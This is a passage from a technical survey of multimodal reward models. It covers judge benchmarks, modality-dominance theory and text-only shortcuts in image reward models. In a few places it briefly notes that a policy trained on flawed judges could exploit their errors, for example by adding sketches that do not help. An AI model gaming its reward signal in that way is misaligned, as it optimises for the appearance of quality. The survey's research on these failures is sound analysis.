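The first image benchmarks tested how well models judge written answers about pictures. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes VL-RewardBench as covering general instructions, the detection of hallucinations (claims about things that aren't in the image) and multimodal reasoning. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers covering six areas, including factual knowledge, reasoning and safety. The best judges in February 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy on it.

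Its successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, appeared in January 2026 and focuses on harder outputs. Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks. The judge compares images made from a description, edited images, responses that alternate text and images (such as an illustrated how-to guide), and solutions to visual puzzles. Some solutions include sketches that a model drew while working out its answer. The benchmark has no audio or video.

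For the first three of these tasks, nine models judged every candidate pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues removed the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the responses in the remaining pairs. The team dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, leaving about half. For the puzzles, annotators marked the reasoning in each solution as correct or flawed, and the team paired good solutions with bad ones.

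| Judge | Image from text | Image editing | Text with images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

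People agreed with each other on about 95% of the pairs in the three generation tasks. Some of the gap between people and models comes from the filtering, which removed pairs that were easy for models and pairs that were hard for people. A judge that scores 75% here would probably score higher on a random sample of pairs.

The table also shows how quickly such scores go out of date, with Gemini 3 Pro beating GPT-4o by 17 points overall and by 28 on visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro is the newest general-purpose model compared in this section, and general-purpose models released during 2026 may score higher. GPT-4o's low scores also matter because it helped to label several of the preference datasets described earlier, and reward models trained on those datasets may have inherited its mistakes.

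Difficulty also varies within a task. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) shows that Gemini 3 Pro judged correctly on 84.6% of edits involving text in an image, but only 68.5% of edits that combine several images.

Most purpose-built reward models did worse than the newer general-purpose ones. ImageReward, from 2023, scored 54.0% on images generated from text. UnifiedReward, a 2025 model by Wang and colleagues for both understanding and generation, scored 59.8%. Preference training improved its score, as its base model scored 50.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of these reward models were trained on the output of older image generators and so judge newer images poorly. EditReward was an exception, scoring about the same as Qwen3-VL-32B on edits to a single image.

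When one solution to a visual puzzle included an image and the other was only text, the judges were biased towards the one with the image. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better solution had the image, and 38.9% of the time when the better one was text. For Gemini 3 Pro the gap was 17.9 points. This bias differs from modality dominance as defined earlier, because the judge may well be reading the text but seems to favour a solution simply for including a picture. A policy trained on these judgments could learn to add sketches whether or not they help.

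Asking a judge several times doesn't remove errors of this kind. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised accuracy by only about 1 point for the GPT and Gemini models tested, and not at all for Qwen3-VL. If the errors were mostly random, voting should have corrected more of them.

### Judging sound and vision together

The benchmarks so far rarely require a judge to combine information from a recording and a picture. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with another benchmark, was built to test this. It has 1,375 items, each with a written question, a sound, and an image or video. In one item, the image shows a window sill with cups and a candle, the recording is of something sliding along a rail, and the question is what is happening. The chosen answer is that someone is pulling the window, and the rejected one is that someone is pulling a door.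 Most of the questions have a single right answer, so a judge that can answer them can usually pick the better response.

Few models accept text, sound and vision at once, so Chan and colleagues use captions to include other models as judges. An audio model describes the recording for judges that accept images but not sound, and a vision model describes the picture for judges that accept sound but not images.

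Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that processes the recording directly, had the highest accuracy, 83.8%. GPT-4o, using captions, reached 81.9% when Qwen2-Audio wrote them and 83.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. These scores alone do not show that a good caption is almost as useful as the recording.

However, the recordings add little to the judges' scores on this benchmark. Without any sound, Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 80.7% and GPT-4o 79.3%. The recording therefore added 3.1 points to Gemini's score, and a caption added between 2.5 and 3.8 points to GPT-4o's. Because sound affects the scores so little, the benchmark can't show much about what captions leave out. Gemini also scored 78.6% with the sound but no picture. Chan and colleagues don't report a run with both removed, which would show how well a judge can do from only the question and the wording of the answers.

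Comparing two smaller models from the same family gives a similar result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which doesn't accept sound, scored 59.0% with no audio information, 67.4% with Qwen2-Audio's captions and 71.7% with Gemini's. Qwen-Omni-7B, which accepts sound, scored 74.0% with the recording and 71.6% without it, so the recording accounts for only 2.4 points of its 15-point lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no audio information.

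The construction of the benchmark probably favours captions as well. Eight models wrote candidate answers and a panel of eight scored them. In each group, six models accepted only sound or only vision and relied on captions for the rest. Chan and colleagues then discarded answers whose scores varied too much across the panel. If a recording contains a decisive detail that the caption omits, such as a sarcastic tone, models given the recording will tend to score the answers differently from models given the caption, and the filter will tend to remove those answers. The surviving labels are probably correct, because the panel had the right answer for reference and people checked every item, but the filter may remove the questions where direct access to the sound matters most.

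Captions may well be enough for questions about a fact that fits in a sentence, such as whether a recording contains a drum, but they are much less likely to be enough for comparing two readings of the same script, which differ in pauses and intonation.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Chan and colleagues divide the judges' mistakes into three types and illustrate each with a case.

In a perception failure, the judge misidentifies what is in one of the inputs. In one example, the question is which of four pictured instruments matches a recording of a drum beat. One answer is the French horn, because it can sustain notes, and the other is the drums. Qwen-Omni-7B preferred the French horn answer, calling it more detailed, and wrote that the correct answer "misinterprets the audio as a drum beat".

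In the example of modality dominance, Qwen-Omni-7B judged two answers to the question of whether the water is making sound in the audio. Splashing is audible throughout the recording, but the video shows a woman standing on a rock with no visible splashes. One answer says no, citing the video, and the other correctly says yes. The model chose the wrong answer and faulted the correct one for not mentioning the visual content. Text often dominates in such models, but here the model gave more weight to the video than to the audio.

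Cross-modal fusion failure occurs when a judge identifies each input correctly but combines them badly. In one example, a video shows a man and a puppy playing in the water at a beach, and the soundtrack has waves and a woman speaking. One answer says that the sound and picture match, and the other says they don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, preferred the second answer because the voice was a woman's, without allowing for the possibility that she was holding the camera.

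Chan and colleagues don't count how often each type occurs, so their examples can't show which is most common. It can also be hard to identify the type from a single verdict. Qwen-Omni-7B may have detected the splashing and ignored it, or it may have failed to detect it, which would be a perception failure. Asking the model to describe the recording on its own would help to distinguish the two. The difference matters because a better audio encoder might help a judge detect splashing but wouldn't make it give more weight to sounds it already detects.

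### Do higher scores mean better rewards?

A benchmark is useful to developers if the judges that score higher on it also select better outputs. Chan and colleagues tested this with Best-of-N sampling, in which MiniCPM-o 2.6 wrote up to 16 answers to each question and several judges each chose one. The correlation between the judges' benchmark scores and the accuracy of their choices was 0.94 on OmniBench and 0.72 on DailyOmni.

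A fifth of the benchmark's questions came from OmniBench, so the higher correlation there is an in-distribution result. DailyOmni is out-of-distribution, which is closer to the situation of a developer with new data. A linear fit to the benchmark scores explains 88% of the variation between judges on OmniBench and 52% on DailyOmni (the squared correlations).

Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 on all four of their tasks, using seven judges and eight candidates per prompt. In one case, having GPT-5 choose among the candidates raised GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, from 32% to 45%.

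Part of such a gain may come from having several answers to choose from. Kong and colleagues controlled for this by comparing their judge, Omni-RRM, with a majority vote over the same five answers. Omni-RRM beat the vote by 0.6 points on images, 0.9 on video and 1.7 on questions about videos with sound. In Ma and colleagues' listening tests, choosing the best of up to ten clips improved generated music, but people still preferred real recordings.

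These experiments all select among finished outputs, and none trains a policy on the judge's scores. Reinforcement learning would test a judge more severely, because the policy can learn to exploit errors that a choice among 16 answers might never expose.

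## Why does one modality come to dominate during training?

If the wording of the captions predicts most preference labels, a network can learn to predict the labels from the wording first, and then little loss remains to train it to use the photo. A reward model with two weights shows how this happens and how large the effect can be.

### A reward model with two weights

Let *t* measure how detailed a caption's prose is, and let *v* measure how well the caption fits the photo. The score is a weighted sum:

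score = *a* × *t* + *b* × *v*

Training adjusts the text weight *a* and the visual weight *b*, which both start at zero. If Δ*t* and Δ*v* are the chosen caption's values minus the rejected caption's, the score difference is:

*d* = *a*Δ*t* + *b*Δ*v*

The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to *d* is −(1 − *P*), so one step of gradient descent on one pair, with learning rate η, gives:

increase in *a* = η(1 − *P*)Δ*t*

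increase in *b* = η(1 − *P*)Δ*v*

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for text reward models with a linear reward head. The factor 1 − *P* appears in both lines and depends only on the total score difference, whichever feature produced it.

| Score difference *d* | Predicted probability *P* | Factor 1 − *P* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
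| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |

Suppose the chosen caption is the more detailed one in 95% of pairs, so that Δ*t* is 1 in those pairs and −1 in the rest. The chosen caption fits the photo better in every pair, but the vision encoder's output reflects this only weakly, so Δ*v* is 0.2. When both features favour the chosen caption, a step adds η(1 − *P*)(Δ*t*)² to the score difference through the text and η(1 − *P*)(Δ*v*)² through the photo, so the text's contribution grows 25 times as fast. Once text alone produces a difference of 3, 1 − *P* on these pairs has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.047. They then update the visual weight at less than a tenth of the original rate, even though scoring by text alone still favours the wrong caption in 5% of all pairs.

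The text weight grows faster in the example only because the text feature is five times as large as the visual one. The loss itself doesn't favour text. If Δ*v* were also 1, the visual weight would grow slightly faster than the text weight, because the fit to the photo is right every time.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect for features of any kind. In its simplest demonstration, a small network learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, the network uses both the horizontal and vertical positions. Shifting the points slightly makes the horizontal position enough to separate the classes, and the network then ignores the vertical position.

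### What the two weights leave out

Visual learning continues largely because of the pairs that text gets wrong, where *d* is −3 and the factor is 0.953. Averaged over the whole dataset, the factor is about 0.09, and half of that comes from the 5% of pairs that text misjudges, so visual learning slows a great deal but doesn't stop. By a rough calculation with small steps, the visual weight in this example needs about 25 times as many steps to correct those pairs as the text weight needs to open a gap of 2.5. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data, so training may well end before those pairs are corrected. If text were right in every training pair, there would be no misjudged pairs to sustain visual learning.

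The choice of optimiser also matters. Most developers use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A feature with small but consistent gradients therefore falls behind less than it would under plain gradient descent.

Real preference pairs differ in how much they change a reward model. Xie and colleagues show that the size of an update at a linear head is 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to the correct preference, multiplied by the distance between the model's internal states for the two responses. Among pairs that the model misjudged equally badly, those with more similar responses produced smaller updates. On a text benchmark, the smallest updates came from reasoning problems, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single step. Two captions that differ only in an invented dog are similar in the same way.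 The corrected answers in RLHF-V, which isolate a visual error, may therefore change a reward model less per pair than two unrelated answers that differ in style, though this is an inference, since Xie and colleagues tested only text.

The toy model's largest omission is pretraining. It starts both weights at zero, whereas a multimodal reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about prose. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the longer a network trained on language alone before images were added, the weaker the activity in its visual layers became and the less its text tokens attended to the image. The paper calls this "vision laziness". A reward model built on such a network would inherit this weakness before training on any preference pairs.

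*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reached a stronger conclusion from a more controlled test. Its networks combined stereo images or several views of an object, so no source was more informative than another, but disruptions early in training still had lasting effects on how the networks combined the sources. The paper infers that attaching a pretrained vision or audio network to a pretrained text network produces representations that miss information available only from combining the two. That inference is too strong as a general rule, since developers have built many capable multimodal models this way, but the experiments give another reason to expect the order of training to matter.

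### Different rates of overfitting

Researchers studied these problems in classifiers well before multimodal reward models existed. In the 2019 video experiments by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, adding sound to a picture-only network lowered its accuracy. Accuracy also fell with every other combination they tried. A network that used sound and optical flow (the motion between frames) scored 58.3%, against 62.1% for optical flow alone. One that used picture, sound and flow scored 70.0%, against 72.6% for the picture alone.

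Overfitting was the immediate cause. The joint network, which used both picture and sound, fitted its training videos better than the picture-only network but had a higher error on new ones. The sound network overfitted most and the picture network least, so by the time the joint network had learned what it could from the picture, it had already used the sound to memorise the training set. Standard remedies barely helped. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the joint network scored only 0.3 points above the picture-only one.

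Wang and colleagues therefore measured each modality's rate of overfitting. *G* is the fall in held-out loss over a stretch of training, and *O* is the growth in the gap between held-out and training loss. Their method, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier, adds another for the combination, and weights each classifier's loss in proportion to *G*/*O*². If the picture has a *G* of 0.2 and an *O* of 0.1, and the sound has a *G* of 0.1 and an *O* of 0.2, the picture's loss gets eight times the weight. Accuracy rose to 74.7% with weights set once at the start and to 75.8% with weights recomputed during training, so the sound was useful.

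### Modality competition

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove that, in a simple case, a network can leave a modality almost entirely unlearned, which different learning rates don't explain. Their network has one layer of neurons for each modality, adds the outputs together and starts training from small random weights. Each class has a characteristic feature in each modality, and each modality sometimes lacks enough information to identify the class.

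The proof depends on the fact that, near zero, a neuron's output rises as the cube or a higher power of its input, so a slightly stronger feature grows faster. With a cube, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the feature's current strength. If two features start at 0.011 and 0.010, the weaker has reached only about 0.1 when the stronger reaches 1. Smaller starting weights or a higher power would widen the gap. Once the network has learned the stronger feature, it predicts the training labels well, the gradients shrink as in the toy model, and the weaker feature remains unlearned until training has nearly converged.

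A modality with a stronger signal is more likely to dominate, but Huang and colleagues prove that even a much weaker modality has a real chance of dominating for a given class, because the random starting weights may give it an advantage. The network still reaches zero training error, so the training error doesn't reveal the problem. On new data, its error rate is roughly an average of the single-modality networks' error rates, weighted by how often each modality dominates. If a network trained on pictures alone has a 2% error rate, one trained on text alone has a 6% error rate, and each modality dominates for half the classes, the joint network has an error rate of about 4%, which is worse than using pictures alone.

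Their experiment on classifying products from text and images shows the effect class by class. When the image encoder from a jointly trained network classified products on its own, its accuracy fell to zero for some classes, such as "fabric", although an image network trained alone had identified some of them.

Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude pretrained encoders, which limits what their theorem implies for reward models. In a network that starts from a pretrained language model, text has a large, systematic advantage from the outset, rather than one that depends on random initial weights. That advantage may still compound during training.

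### Gradient modulation

A joint network can beat both single-modality networks and still underuse its inputs. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) found this on VGGSound, a collection of videos labelled by sound event. Their joint network classified the videos best, but its vision and audio encoders, tested separately, each did worse than an encoder trained alone on the same modality. The gap was larger for vision, as one might expect in a dataset chosen for its sounds.

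Their explanation is essentially the toy model with many classes. The network adds a score from the audio to a score from the video and sends both encoders a single error signal based on the total. When one modality already gives the right class a high score, the other modality's encoder receives little signal.

Their remedy slows down the modality that is ahead. For each batch of examples, they compute the probability that each modality's half of the network would give to the right class. The ratio for video is:

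ρ = (sum of video's probabilities) / (sum of audio's probabilities)

The ratio for audio is the inverse. Each encoder's gradient is then multiplied by a coefficient *k*:

*k* = 1 − tanh(αρ) if ρ > 1, and *k* = 1 otherwise

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. If video averages 0.6 and audio 0.3, ρ is 2 for video. With α at 0.5, *k* is 0.24, so video learns at about a quarter of its usual speed while audio learns at full speed. The correction starts abruptly: a modality that is only just ahead has its gradient cut to 0.54 of its usual size. Smaller gradients carry less of the random variation that helps networks generalise, so Peng and colleagues add random noise to compensate. They report improvements on several audio-visual tasks.

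This formula would be difficult to apply to a typical multimodal reward model because it requires a separate score for each modality. The language model mixes words and image patches in its attention layers long before the reward head produces a score.

### Noise that shares neurons with useful features

Chaudhuri and colleagues instead argue that a modality can collapse even if it gets plenty of gradient, because the network can't separate that modality's noise from another modality's useful features. Neural networks often use one neuron for several unrelated features. Suppose a neuron in a reward model responds both to accurate wording in a caption and to meaningless patterns of light in a photo. Weakening the neuron would remove the visual noise but also lose useful information about the wording. If the network keeps the neuron, the noise can cancel out useful visual features, and the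 photo as a whole then contributes almost nothing.

They attribute the sharing to gradient descent's known tendency to find solutions that use few independent directions, even when the network has room for more. They also argue that the problem worsens as modalities are added. For *m* modalities, their lower bound on the fraction of neurons that mix modalities is *m*(*m* − 1) times the squared size of the smallest encoder's output, divided by the squared total size.

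The theory has three weaknesses. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the growth as quadratic, but with encoders of equal size the bound simplifies to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of modalities. This is the chance that two randomly chosen features belong to different modalities, and it rises only from 1/2 for two modalities to 2/3 for three. Their definition of features that cancel out is inconsistent as written, because it requires two quantities of information to add up to zero and at least one to be positive, but neither can be negative. Two of the main theorems also assume that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the label, a limitation they acknowledge.

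The experiments are more persuasive. In most of them, Chaudhuri and colleagues use MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, to predict whether patients will die or be readmitted. The encoder for the collapsed modality learned less through joint training than an identical encoder that also had its own prediction loss, and the gap grew as they added modalities. Too little gradient could produce the same gap, so this result doesn't decide between the explanations. A second experiment distinguishes them better. When the researchers gave the neglected modality more weight, the combined representation lost independent directions, and the number fell sharply at around four times the normal weight. If the modality had only lacked gradient, the extra weight should have added useful information, but the drop suggests that it added mostly tangled noise.

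One remedy is distillation, which trains the weak modality's encoder to produce representations similar to the strong one's. Another, called Explicit Basis Reallocation, adds a small network that is trained to identify which modality a representation came from. The encoders learn to prevent this while preserving the information needed for the main prediction, and a further layer then maps each representation back to its original size. Added to an existing model called MUSE, distillation raised the score for predicting deaths from 0.920 to 0.935, and reallocation raised it to 0.938, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For predicting readmission, MUSE alone scored 0.735, compared with 0.740 with distillation and 0.760 with reallocation. These gains are modest, and bringing modalities closer together carries a risk for reward models, because the detail that decides between two captions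 may appear only in the photo.

Joint training can also damage the strong modality. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* tested humour classifiers in which text, sound and video all attend to one another. The text pathway's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 56.4% after fusion. The paper's remedy passes the strongest modality through fusion unchanged and lets the weaker ones attend to it. This guarantees that the strong pathway keeps its accuracy, so the final prediction is a better test of the method. That prediction beat the best single modality by up to 8.25%.

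### Does balancing measure the right thing?

A modality that the network learns quickly may not help on new data. Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* that most balancing methods confuse learning speed with usefulness. Losses and gradients show how fast a modality fits the training set, but it may fit fast because it is informative, because the network has memorised it, or because it contains a shortcut. Speech researchers met a similar problem in the 1990s when they combined sound with lip movements. They found that a source's fit to a statistical model was a poor guide to its reliability, and instead chose weights to reduce recognition errors.

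Kaffeza and colleagues compared four balancing methods on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, two collections of videos labelled with the speaker's sentiment. The table gives the accuracy without balancing, then the change in percentage points for each method, averaged over five runs. The last row shows a simpler alternative, which trains each encoder separately before joint training.

| Method | Sound and video, MOSI | Text and video, MOSI | Sound and video, MOSEI | Text and video, MOSEI |
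|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No balancing | 54.93% | 74.35% | 32.55% | 43.99% |
| Gradient modulation | −1.63 | +0.69 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Gradient modulation with noise | −2.45 | −0.85 | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| AGM | −1.20 | +0.26 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| PMR | −3.41 | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.30 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.44 | +0.59 | +0.79 |
| Separate training first | −3.47 | +1.37 | 0.00 | +1.23 |

No balancing method helped in all four cases, and most of the gains were under one point. Some gains also depended on the optimiser. ReconBoost's gain of 0.79 points on text and video became a loss of 0.09 points when Kaffeza and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent.

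They then built artificial data to isolate the problem. In one version, a modality that the network learns quickly is also reliable on new data. Gradient modulation suppressed it anyway, and test accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. In another version, the quickly learned modality predicts the labels perfectly in training but not in testing, much like a text-only shortcut. Gradient modulation was right to suppress this one, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

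In another artificial test, a hidden bit determined which modality to trust for each example, and the network could recover the bit only by combining both inputs. Networks with a single modality scored about 50%, an ordinary joint network scored 88%, and adding gradient modulation lowered this to 76%. Matching a caption to a photo is a similar problem, because it is impossible to tell from either one alone whether they agree.

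Kaffeza and colleagues recommend measuring each modality's value by its effect on held-out accuracy, but their results on real data give only weak support for this. When they chose a single weight for each modality after training, weights based on training loss did about as well as weights chosen on held-out data. On MOSI with text and video, the training-loss weights reached 80.0% accuracy and the held-out weights 79.9%. They also estimate that choosing the best weights for each example could raise accuracy from 79.9% to 88.6% on MOSI with all three modalities. But they used the correct answers to choose those weights, so some of the estimated gain comes from lucky guesses.

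The objection is also weaker for Gradient-Blending, which already uses held-out data. Wang and colleagues found that it works as well with held-out accuracy as with held-out loss. Kaffeza and colleagues didn't include Gradient-Blending in their comparison.

### When unequal reliance is correct

Balancing methods usually assume that each modality should contribute about equally. *PDMP* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by varying the ratio of audio's contribution to video's in two classifiers. On CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, accuracy was highest when audio contributed 0.71 times as much as video. On AVE, a set of videos of audible events, moving towards equal contributions lowered accuracy.

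A network can learn one modality faster even when another is more informative. On CREMA-D, a network trained on audio and video learns the audio faster, but video gives better results when each is trained alone. Balancing helps there because it slows the learning of audio, and favouring video even more improves results further. On AVE, audio is faster to learn and more informative, so slowing it removes useful information. Wei and colleagues therefore train a network on each modality separately, identify the more accurate one, and increase its gradients in joint training. They reduce the other modality's gradients only if it was learning faster.

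*Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) similarly proposes that each modality contribute according to how much reliable information it can supply, adjusted for each example. A single ratio for a whole dataset can't do this. If a user attaches a photo of a broken window and asks for a polite email to the landlord, a reward model may be able to choose between two drafts by their tone, but it should rely on the photo if the user asks how many panes are broken.

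Wei and colleagues rank modalities by how accurate each is on its own, which would fail in a reward model that judges answers about images. Both answers in a pair share the image, so the image alone will always appear useless, even when the right judgment depends on it, and the method would always favour the text. In image generation, the two candidates share a written prompt instead, so the prompt alone would appear useless and the method would favour the images, even if that meant rewarding attractive pictures that don't match the prompt. A fairer measure would be how much held-out accuracy falls when the shared input is removed or replaced.

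### How far the results apply to reward models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Wang, Huang, Peng, Chaudhuri, Wei, Kaffeza and their colleagues trained networks to label videos, products, hospital records or recordings of people, often with separate encoders joined only near the output. None of them trained a reward model on preference pairs. Xie and colleagues did, but only with text. The shared factor in the Bradley-Terry gradient follows mathematically for any modality, but these studies don't show whether it causes much of the neglect in real multimodal reward models.

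Retrieval models are closer in design. *MiMIC* compares Marvel, which feeds image features into a language model as most multimodal reward models do, with UniVL-DR, which encodes images and text separately and adds the results. When the models searched uncaptioned images for the one matching a written query, Marvel's top 100 results contained the right image only 9.5% of the time, compared with 34.8% for UniVL-DR. UniVL-DR had a different weakness, placing images and texts with similar meanings far apart. *MiMIC* reduces Marvel's problem by randomly removing captions during training and by mixing in representations of the image or text alone. This remedy would need adapting for reward models, because removing the answer from a preference pair leaves nothing to judge, whereas a search document without its caption still has an image to find.

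Fine-tuning studies of multimodal language models also suggest that text may not always dominate. In *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how much the language model and the vision encoder changed during training on a series of tasks. The language model changed more on some tasks and the vision encoder on others. A larger change doesn't prove greater reliance, but it suggests that the balance between modalities depends on the training data as well as on the head start from pretraining. If developers freeze a reward model's vision encoder, as Jin and colleagues did, only the language model and the reward head can adjust that balance.

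## Do reward models for images judge from the text alone?

Many reward models for images rely almost entirely on the text. Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that scalar reward models for answers about images can be almost as accurate without the images as with them on test pairs from the same source as their training data. The models' accuracy falls sharply on pairs from other sources. Later tests found that many generative judges also neglect images, although the best recent ones react strongly to a missing or wrong image. Judges of speech often do no better with the recording than with a transcript.

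### Training on one dataset and testing on three

Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets: VLFeedback, whose labels come from AI ratings; POVID, whose labels come from planted errors; and RLHF-V, whose labels come from human corrections. Each reward model started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They tested each one on held-out pairs from all three datasets, with no image appearing in both training and test data.

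| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Mean accuracy was 91.4% in-distribution (the diagonal of the table) and 68.1% out-of-distribution. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID and did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. All three datasets contain questions and captions about images, and in each the better answer is meant to be the more faithful and helpful one, so a model that had learned to check answers against images should have done reasonably well on all of them.

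The amount of training data explains little of this. The model trained on VLFeedback, the largest of the three datasets with about 79,000 training prompts, transferred best. But when Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 prompts, fewer than RLHF-V has, mean out-of-distribution accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

### Removing the images

To find out how much the images contributed, Li and colleagues removed them from training, testing or both. The table shows in-distribution accuracy.

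| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

The second row is mainly a finding about the datasets. A model that never processed an image lost only 1.2 points, so the wording of the answers is almost enough to predict the labels. The text-only models did much worse on the other datasets, so they had learned text-only shortcuts rather than a general sense of what makes a good answer.

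The last row is more informative about ordinary multimodal reward models, which were trained with images and lost only 2.8 points when the images were removed at test time. This doesn't prove that they ignored the images when they had them, because a model that uses both text and image can still do well with either one if both point to the right answer. Testing what a model relies on requires pairs where the wording points to the wrong answer.

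### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Li and colleagues find these pairs with a text-only model, which starts from the same weights as the full model and is trained on the same training pairs without the images. They run it on an out-of-distribution test set and divide the test pairs into those it ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly. Shortcut-Failure Degradation is the full model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

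Suppose the text-only model ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly. The full model ranks 54 of those 60 correctly, or 90%, but only 20 of the other 40, or 50%. The degradation is the difference, 40 points. It would be zero for a full model that ranked every pair correctly. Across the six out-of-distribution tests, the degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points, with a mean of 39.5.

Doubtful or mistaken labels, rather than shortcuts, probably explain some of that gap. Pairs with such labels are hard for any model, so they will tend to fall in the group that the text-only model gets wrong and lower the full model's accuracy there too. Testing only on pairs where several annotators agree would remove some of this effect. But a mean gap of almost 40 points is hard to attribute to label errors alone.

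### How POVID reveals the rejected answer

The details that POVID adds to its rejected answers are often irrelevant to the question. If the question is what the woman in the park is doing, the correct answer might be "She is reading on a bench." The altered version might add that a dog is dozing at her feet. A reward model can reject the second answer because it strays from the question, without checking whether the photo contains a dog. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers in one POVID example, neither the full model nor the text-only model scored the correct answer higher.

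Length is another clue to which answer was chosen. The chosen answer is longer in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, compared with 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. Ignoring ties, a rule that always picked the shorter answer would be right about 68% of the time on POVID and 32% on RLHF-V. This may partly explain why the POVID model did so badly on RLHF-V.

Balancing the lengths of the answers doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues removed test pairs until chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to be longer, and the text-only models became only slightly less accurate. The models must have been using other cues as well, and developers can balance only the cues that someone has identified.

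Li and colleagues also divided the images into more patches to make them easier to use. This improved transfer somewhat for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, which fits the earlier explanation that networks learn the easiest features first. But going from 6 patches to 12 barely reduced Shortcut-Failure Degradation.

### Giving more weight to the pairs that text gets wrong

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose leaves the dataset as it is and changes how much each pair counts. It trains two copies of the same reward model side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, it computes the Bradley-Terry loss of both copies, *L*_full and *L*_text, and multiplies the full model's loss by this weight:

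weight = *L*_text / (*L*_full + *L*_text)

The weight is high when the text-only twin does badly and the full model does well. The training algorithm treats the weight as a fixed number, so the full model can't reduce its loss by changing it. Developers discard the twin after training, so scoring takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model.

The table shows the calculation for three pairs. The last column is the weight multiplied by the full model's 1 − *P*, which sets how strongly training on a pair pushes its two scores apart.

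| Text-only loss | Full loss | Weight | 1 − *P* | Weighted push |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the first pair, the wording points to the wrong answer and the image helps, so the pair gets a high weight. The second pair is easy for both models and gets a middling weight of 0.5, which has little effect because its loss is already close to zero. In the third pair, the text-only model predicts the label better than the full model does. The full model could still learn from this pair, but it would probably learn the shortcut, so the formula reduces the pair's influence.

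Li and colleagues also interpret the weight in terms of information. The text leaves some uncertainty, and ρ is the share of it that the image removes. If both models had learned everything they could from their inputs, the weight would be 1/(2 − ρ). It would be 0.5 for a pair in which the image adds nothing, and 1 for a pair in which the image removes all the remaining uncertainty. Weights below 0.5, as in the third case, arise only because real models don't learn everything they could.

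The weighting can reduce the effect of mislabelled pairs. Suppose an annotator mistakenly chooses the caption with the invented dog. If the text-only twin has learned to favour detailed prose, its loss on this label will be low, perhaps 0.2. A full model that detects no dog might have a loss of 2.0. The pair's weight is then only 0.09.

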